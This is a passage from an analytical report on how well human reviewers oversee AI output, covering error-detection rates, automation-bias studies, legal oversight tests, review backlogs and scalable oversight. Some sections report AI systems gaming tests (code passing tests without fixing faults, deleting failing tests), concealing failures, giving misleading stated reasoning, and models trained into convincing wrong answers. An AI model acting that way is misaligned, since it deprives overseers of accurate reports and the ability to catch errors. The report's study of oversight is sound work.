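Explanations can also be wrong about the software itself. Many tools for explaining a complex model estimate after the fact which inputs mattered. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, warn that such tools can report that a model is unbiased when it is not. They add that there is still no good way to measure how much an explanation helps, and that oversight rests on the assumption that people can do it effectively. When a language model writes the explanation, it can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one.

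A persuasive explanation could make the final decisions worse. Say the diabetes program advises on 100 patients and is wrong about 10. The doctor reads every explanation and accepts the recommendations that convince her, which include 81 of the 90 right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. She finds the right drug for the 2 patients whose wrong recommendations she rejects, but she gives the wrong drug to the 9 whose right recommendations she rejects. In total, 17 patients get the wrong drug, compared with 10 if she had followed the program every time. Her detection rate is 20 per cent and her false-overturn rate is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and a good doctor may do much better, but a reviewer this poor could satisfy both laws as long as she had the program's reasons and the power to reject its recommendations.

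It can fairly be said in the designers' defence that no product rule can guarantee good judgment, since a provider cannot choose the deployer's staff and software makers do not train doctors. This is a weaker defence of exempting a product from outside examination on the ground that a person can review its advice, because the patient bears the risk if that person cannot in fact judge the advice.

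### What a regulator could verify

An inspector can fairly easily check whether a user has the power to overrule a hiring system, by logging in as a recruiter, reversing a rejection and seeing whether the rejection email still goes out. Checking whether the user has access to the system's reasons is also manageable, since the inspector can read the screen and consider whether a typical user would understand it.

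A reviewer's ability to judge is much harder to inspect. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires capability, but that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as who had the task and what training they received. That is true if the regulator inspects only documents, but it could also test the reviewers. It could give a company's recruiters 200 old cases with known answers, including 50 in which the software was wrong, and count how many of the software's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they change. If they caught 40 of the 50 errors, their estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

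Such a test needs independently known correct answers, which in recruitment mostly limits it to simple facts such as degrees. The test may also overstate how well the reviewers catch errors, because they know that someone is watching and a quarter of the test cases contain errors. If the software is normally wrong once in a hundred cases, a recruiter who reviews 20 a day encounters one error a week and may have stopped expecting any. Bauer makes the related point that people lose the ability to oversee a system precisely when the system is good. The test result would also go out of date when the provider updated the software or the best recruiter left.

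In both jurisdictions, the regulator might never examine the system. A European provider that exempts its own system must at least keep a record that an authority can request. An American developer that believes its software meets the four criteria does not have to notify the FDA, so the agency may learn of the product only from an advertisement or a complaint. The FDA can bring exempt software back under the device rules, but only after finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

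Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes contracts in which a provider promises to pay its client if the provider's human oversight fails. A provider whose overseers rarely catch anything would lose money on such promises, so making one would be evidence that the oversight works. The payment must exceed the client's loss, because clients cannot always prove a failure. If a failure costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the provider must promise €200,000 for the client to break even on average. But a court that allows compensation only for the actual loss would cut this to €100,000, and the client would recover only half its losses on average. English courts can enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted keeping capable human overseers as such an interest.

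## How many errors human reviewers catch

Whether a provider could reasonably make such a promise depends on how often its overseers improve on the machine's work. Researchers have measured this many times, mostly on tasks that people can do unaided, such as reading a mammogram or choosing between job applicants. Tasks that nobody could do unaided raise further difficulties. Even on familiar tasks, a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

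### When review adds errors

Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-overturn rate. Suppose that the reviewer sees every output and corrects each error she catches, and that all errors cost the same. Review then removes errors from a share p·d of the outputs and adds errors to a share (1 − p)·f, so it helps only if

p·d > (1 − p)·f

In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A human reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly changes 3 per cent of the right decisions. She corrects 8 of the 20 errors and makes about 29 new ones among the 980 right decisions, so the total rises from 20 to about 41.

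To break even, she would have to spoil no more than 8 of the 980, which means keeping f below about 0.8 per cent. The limit gets tighter as the system improves:

| System's error rate (p) | Highest f if the reviewer catches 40% of errors | Highest f if she catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Equivalently, more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. In the example, only 8 of her about 37 changes are right. An organisation can check this by investigating only the cases she changed, instead of finding the correct answer to all 1,000.

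The limit may tighten faster than the table suggests, because the errors that remain in a better system can be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on the mistakes of commercial face recognition software. Even untrained reviewers significantly reduced the number of false matches. But at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 100,000, their detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings. The strangers it still confused presumably looked very alike. If p fell from 2 to 0.2 per cent and d from 40 to 20 per cent, a reviewer who spoiled more than one right output in 2,500 would add more errors than they removed.

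Some errors do more harm than others. The review in the example is still worth having if each of the system's errors does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each of the reviewer's. A welfare office might reasonably judge the difference to be that large if the system's errors cut off people who need the money, while the reviewer's errors result in payments to a few people who don't qualify.

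### Results across many experiments

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, and worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23, a small effect.

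In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly evidence about reviewers. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either, by 0.46. Adding a person to a stronger AI made the result worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54.

One of the experiments shows both patterns. In classifying bird images, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred images. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust themselves over the machine.

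Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a version of the analysis for generative AI in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier one and comes from almost entirely different studies.

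Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI working alone. In the other cases, the experimenters could see that AI helped people but could not tell whether people made the AI's answers worse. An employer that compares its staff's work before and after buying a system has the same problem.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Averages like these do not separate the detection rate from the false-overturn rate. Experiments in which some of the advice is wrong come closer.

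In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

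If we take these numbers as rough values of d and f, the very experienced readers would have left 11 or 12 errors in the 40 mammograms, about as many as the suggestions contained, and the least experienced would have turned 12 errors into about 15. These results are discouraging, especially since the suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time, which gave the readers far more errors to correct than a good product would.

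Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

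*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested 46 doctors with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

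The published counts imply, however, that CORA alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time:

| | CORA's answer was wrong | CORA's answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 92 | 644 |
| Doctor's final answer was right | 31 | 577 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 61 | 67 |

The doctors removed 31 of the 92 errors, a detection rate of 34 per cent, and added 67, a false-overturn rate of about 10 per cent. The total therefore rose to 128. In most of the 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one.

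This comparison probably makes the machine look better than it is. The questions came from existing examination sets, which the underlying model might have seen in training, and the researchers asked the doctors not to look anything up. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA with the same model scored only 62.2 per cent. The two formats are not directly comparable, but a doctor would have much more to correct at that error rate.

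Other groups of clinicians behave differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated a percentage from tissue samples, with 25 per cent as the critical threshold. In 560 assessments, AI advice moved their estimates across the threshold only 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who did not rely on AI much. A detection rate measured in one hospital department may therefore not hold in another.

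### Hiring, lending and public services

In recruitment, a reviewer may miss an AI's bias because no single recommendation looks wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview, in up to four scenarios each. The main candidates were about equally qualified, and the researchers varied the names and club memberships that signalled their race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Some people followed the biased recommendations even though they thought they were poor.

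Every recommended candidate was qualified, so a recruiter who checked only whether each choice was defensible would have found nothing to correct, even though the overall pattern of recommendations was discriminatory.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

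Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals followed both models equally often, but not closely. Even when a model's grades for two applicants clearly differed, they chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The generic model still tilted the professionals' choices against women and Italians.

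The experiment also shows that the number of errors reviewers catch depends on what counts as an error. In the hiring task, the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at 91 per cent against 85 in the researchers' checks. Judging reviewers only by the performance of the people they hired could therefore reward them for following the generic model, even though it was discriminatory.

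Evidence from public administration is mixed. In a 2023 article, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them wary.

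### Explanations, timing and workload

The product rules are based on the assumption that explanations help a reviewer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but that comparison is exploratory and does not show that they got better at rejecting wrong advice.

Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers may get worse at catching errors when a machine cites passages that seem to support its answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, but other work is consistent with the results. *AI Consilium*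 (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove that harm. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe people who failed to learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

If an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, it lowers both d and f. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, this may well reduce total errors but leave the reviewer almost useless as a check.

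Asking people to decide before they see the advice, by contrast, helps them catch errors. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. One group judged classroom scenarios before seeing a recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading. In those cases, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for the group that judged first as for the group that saw the recommendation first. For example, if the group that saw the recommendation first got 40 per cent right, the group that judged first would get about 56 per cent right.

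When the advice was good, the group that judged first did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real one. Such a loss of accuracy would matter more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2 per cent, raising d by 16 percentage points prevents about three errors in 1,000 decisions, and raising f by a third of a percentage point would cancel that gain. People who judge first can also still be misled. Chanda's doctors answered first, yet they gave up 17 of those 48 right answers.

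In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned a right judgment in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. Heavy workload can also make people ignore a machine. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that doctors became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional one they received during an appointment.

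Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment on searching images of luggage, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Most experiments on AI advice use error rates of a quarter to a half, so they may overstate d, as an inspector's test would. They may also overstate f, because people who expect few errors raise fewer false alarms.

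Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at reviewing them. Reviewers receive one approval request after another and stop reading them closely. Over the longer term, they do less of the underlying work and lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. If a developer then trains the agent on their approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research and contains no new measurements, and its claim about long-term loss of skill has the least direct evidence.

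Proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices them. Planted errors measure only the share of errors a reviewer catches, so an employer would also have to check whether the reviewer accepts outputs known to be correct.

### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies require. The second is that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

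Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system hoping to combine the strengths of human and machine, but may get the weaknesses of both. They distinguish nine roles for that person, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting someone's dignity, bearing responsibility and slowing things down. These roles can conflict. An employee whose job is to slow the process down cannot do it well if her manager also expects her to clear 400 files a day. They recommend that lawmakers specify which role they intend the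 person to fill and regulate the person and machine as one system, as the law does with railways and nuclear plants.

This second argument fits the evidence better than a general claim that oversight fails. The doctors who used CORA made the machine's answers worse on average, but they would still be needed if it stopped working. A low detection rate is a serious objection mainly when the law allows a risky system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even if he is too pessimistic, because an agency whose reviewers do well could show it.

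### Where review works

Some reviewers do well outside the laboratory. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were more likely to override the miscalculated scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. Unlike the HR manager who saw only the data from a faulty clock, the staff had information besides the score, because they had taken the call and could look at the family's records.

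Citations can help when they point to something the reviewer can check by looking. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court may rule for the creditor by default, but somebody should first check the creditor's documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that suggests answers and cites the relevant passages. People who used it made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address, and worked faster. A reviewer can check an address by seeing whether it is on the page, but CORA's citations were harder to use because a passage about the right disease could look like support for the wrong answer.

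Specialists can also become more accurate when they work with a strong system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy improved after AI assistance more often than it fell, and fell in only 0.6 per cent of observations. That percentage covers all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, so it does not measure how often the pathologists caught the AI's errors.

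An organisation can also choose which outputs people review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, using rules that accept some answers automatically and send others to a clinician. Two systems of almost equal accuracy needed quite different amounts of human review. They argue that the organisation's ability to identify the wrong answers and send those to a person is what matters.

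Having the reviewer check only the decisions picked out by a filter can greatly reduce errors, even if the reviewer is no better than before. Suppose a filter picks out 100 of the 1,000 decisions in the first example, including 15 of the 20 errors. The same reviewer, with a detection rate of 40 per cent and a false-overturn rate of 3 per cent, now corrects 6 errors and adds 2 or 3. The total falls from 20 to 16 or 17, whereas reviewing every decision raised it to 41. No one reviews the 5 errors that the filter missed.

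## When AI output is too much, too fast or too hard to check

When a system produces more than its reviewers can read, someone has to choose what they read, whether or not there is a good way to choose. AI output can also be hard to check for reasons other than volume and speed. There may be no known right answer to compare it with, its mistakes may be convincing, or the reasoning behind it may be hidden. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume but much less with the other problems.

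### More output than reviewer time

A simple formula gives the share of outputs that reviewers can check:

share checked = reviewer time ÷ (number of outputs × time per check)

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 600 claims a day, a proper check takes five minutes, and one reviewer has six hours a day for checking. She can check 72 of the 600 claims, or 12 per cent. The insurer would need nine reviewers to check every claim.

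If the other 528 claims each day have to wait for her, 10,560 will be waiting after 20 working days, and she would need another 147 days to clear them. She could instead spend 36 seconds on each of the day's 600 claims, but she may catch no more errors that way. If she catches 80 per cent of the errors in claims she checks for five minutes, and only 10 per cent in claims she checks for 36 seconds, she will catch about a tenth of the day's errors either way.

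*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of pressure on reviewers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

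The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Because the volume of pull requests also grew, this implies that about nine times as many went without human review as before. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. This suggests that reviewers had little spare time for careful review and simply approved most of the extra work.

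It is less clear what the company lost. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and they accepted proposed changes at about the same rate as before. Perhaps the human reviews that no longer took place had never caught much, or AI reviewers caught the same problems. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems. They found no sudden drop in quality, which is reassuring, but quality could still have declined slowly.

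Extra reviewers don't help when an output takes effect before anyone could check it, so speed is a different problem from volume. The warship's gun is an extreme case, but AI agents create the same problem in offices. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's supervisor may have to follow its plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other software, which it produces faster than a person can review.

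Courts are slower still. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that legal processes deal with an agent's conduct slowly and only afterwards. They mention a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after one of the alleged cyberattacks that prompted it. They have an interest in stressing the problem because they are promoting their own system for registering AI agents, but a court cannot be the check on a decision that takes effect in seconds.

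### A backlog of software flaws

Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. Its public ledger listed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17 per cent, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

The backlog was also growing. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), there were over 29,000 candidates in early October, and people had reviewed about 6,000. Over the next few weeks, the models added almost 9,000 candidates while the firms reviewed a few hundred.

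Many of these flaws are fairly easy to check one at a time, because a reviewer can often run the software and see whether it fails in the way the model described. But there can be too many outputs for people to check, even when a reviewer could easily check any one of them.

Anthropic has passed part of the work on to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws to them, 3,225 without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and fixed 629 of the flaws.

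A critical review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. The review also covers reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the validation to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

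The curl figures conflict with the 94.2 per cent less than they seem to. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer does not intend to fix. A firm can therefore count a report as correct even if it is useless to the maintainer. Curl is also only one project. But the 94.2 per cent rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, because the reviewed ones were not a random sample.

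### When nobody knows the right answer

Enough reviewers could eventually work through a list of software flaws. For other outputs, even an expert with plenty of time has nothing definite to compare the answer with.

Research proposals are a good example. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to judge 135 proposals that a Claude model had written for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

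Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so Baig and colleagues could measure only how often researchers preferred the same one. Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. It reached 68 per cent only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

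The researchers then built a test from 92 pairs in which one judge was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that experts would agree with that judge on 77 per cent of these pairs, while the best AI model they tried agreed on 60 per cent. These were fairly clear cases, and experts would agree much less often about proposals in general.

It is also a measure of agreement, which can differ a great deal from accuracy. If two reviewers each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in a share a² + (1 − a)² of cases. Agreement of 77 per cent would then mean that each was right about 87 per cent of the time, and agreement of 53 per cent would mean about 62 per cent. But if the reviewers share a mistaken idea of what makes research useful, they could agree 77 per cent of the time and be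 wrong about most of the pairs, and we cannot tell from the scores which is the case.

When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion. Six minutes is short for judging months of research, and more time might help somewhat. Better conditions could raise agreement, but there would still be no right answer to compare the judgments against, so nobody could calculate a detection rate or a false-overturn rate for the judges.

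The law often relies on judgments of this kind, such as whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. There is no set of known correct answers to that question, so an inspector could not test a commander on old cases either.

### Convincing mistakes

Even when a right answer exists, a careful reviewer with no automation bias may accept a wrong one because it looks right.

Training can make such mistakes more common. Developers often improve a language model by having people rate its answers and then adjusting it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, the training rewards both. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, giving people between three and ten minutes to judge an answer. The training was not intended to mislead anyone. It made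 the models no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

Newer models also make convincing mistakes, though perhaps for other reasons. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated security flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. The result suggests that AI-written repairs cannot clear the backlog of flaws without skilled people to examine them. Six difficult flaws are too small and too hard a sample to establish how often AI repairs fail in general, and newer models may do better.

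Automatic tests also affect which mistakes reach a reviewer. Suppose 30 of 100 repairs are wrong and the tests stop 20 of those. The other 10 passed, so a reviewer who relies on the test results will catch none of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests, and other studies in which people treated fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

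### Hidden reasoning

A reviewer who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge how the system reached it. If an agent's notes show that it deleted a failing test to make a program pass, she can reject the program without understanding the rest of it. This works only if the agent records its reasoning accurately. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and others whose reports concealed failures.

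*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. This seems right, since a manager can hardly justify a decision if nobody can find out why the system recommended it.

### Checking what nobody could have produced

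People can still check some AI work that they could not do themselves, and mathematics offers strong evidence of this. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002, and specialists had been trying to prove it ever since. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing.

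The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found much of the text unclear and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. People could therefore establish that the conjecture was true well before they could explain why.

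There is a similar but smaller gap between finding and checking a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the least total weight. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to check a proposed tree in time proportional to the size of the network. For many years afterwards, the only known general methods for finding one that fast relied on random choices.

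### What a proof checker settles

A checkable certificate is evidence, supplied with an output, that a simple, trusted procedure can verify. The two factors of RSA-896 are one example, and a Lean proof is another. To produce a Lean proof, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the argument in exact code. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

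The result doesn't depend on how the author found the proof or how persuasively it reads, so a certificate can avoid the problems of both convincing mistakes and hidden reasoning. It also helps when there is too much to read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

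People still need to check the list of assumptions behind a Lean proof, which the software can print, because an author can leave a step unproved or add an extra assumption. They also have to trust Lean's core program, though it is small enough for experts to examine and for others to write independent versions.

Checking that the formal statement matches what its author meant is often harder. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its payment software never takes an account below zero. A programmer records amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and writes the requirement as "the balance minus the payment is at least zero". In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 80 equals 0. The requirement is then true of any payment software, so Lean would accept the proof even if the software pays out €80 from an account holding €50.

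A person therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, and for a famous conjecture, many specialists know what the theorem and definitions should say. But a bank that writes its own requirement may have only one or two people who understand both the payments and the code.

AI now does some of the translation as well. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* carried an article on how AI is changing mathematics by "autoformalizing" proofs, or turning ordinary mathematical writing into formal code. If the AI translates the theorem too, someone still needs to compare the result with the original, since a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

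Certificates are available only for questions that someone can state exactly, and the question of which applicant would make the best planner has no formal statement. Software security falls in between. A program that crashes on demand proves that a flaw exists, so reviewers can readily confirm individual findings, but a repair that stops that crash may leave an attacker other ways in.

### How the legal tests fail

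The legal tests differ in what happens when checking stops working. In the table below, "on paper" means that someone could still meet the written requirements although the reviewer no longer catches mistakes. "Openly" means that an inspector could find the failure in ordinary records or in the product itself, without testing the reviewer. The weapons row uses the non-binding text from September 2026.

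| Test | Too much or too fast | No known right answer | Convincing mistakes | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents: mental steps | On paper; examiners do not consider checking | On paper | On paper | On paper |
| Weapons: human control and judgment | On paper; there is no minimum time for a decision | On paper; a commander can still record an assessment | On paper | On paper; the text no longer mentions explainability |
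| Data protection: meaningful human involvement | Openly, if records show the time spent on each case | On paper | On paper | Openly in the EU if the decision is automated, because the person can demand an explanation |
| EU AI Act: human oversight | Mostly on paper; there is no minimum time for a review | On paper | On paper | Mostly on paper; the overseer must be able to interpret the output, but not necessarily see the reasoning |
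| US clinical software: reviewable basis | Openly if the decision is time-critical; on paper if the doctor is merely busy | On paper | On paper; the stated reasons look sound | Openly; the doctor has no basis to review |

AI output that is too hard for people to check doesn't change the patent test, because that test was never about checking. A task too large for any person to do may even help an applicant at the Patent Office.

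In the other rows, the visible failures all involve speed, volume or hidden reasoning. An inspector can compare the number of cases with the hours worked and see whether the software gives reasons. But the records look the same whether a reviewer accepts a right answer or a convincing mistake, and they look just as good when nobody knows the right answer.

Even the open failures can go unnoticed, depending on what the organisation records. If the insurer's reviewer spends 36 seconds on each claim, a log of her time will show it. A list showing only that she approved 600 claims might not, unless someone divided her working day by that number. Similarly, if the software company recorded only the reviewer's name and the date, the silent approvals there would look acceptable.

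An open failure is also more useful if it triggers another protection. Software for time-critical medical decisions comes under the FDA's device rules, and a hiring decision with only a token review comes under Article 22. The September text on weapons has no such fallback. It does not require the army to slow down or use a different weapon if officers have too little time to examine their targets. After a mistaken strike, investigators might find that an officer had approved the target as the procedure required.

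## Methods for overseeing AI that is more capable than its overseer

An officer who approves the wrong target may have had no way to see the mistake. Scalable oversight research develops methods that let a weaker overseer judge or train a more capable AI system. Some methods help the overseer check individual answers, while others use the overseer's judgments to train the system so that it gives good answers even when nobody checks them. In experiments, a weaker AI model often stands in for the human overseer because testing people is slow and expensive.

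*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that people can perform, tasks that they can only check, and tasks whose results they cannot judge even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. Scalable oversight is mainly about the third kind.

### Sandwiching

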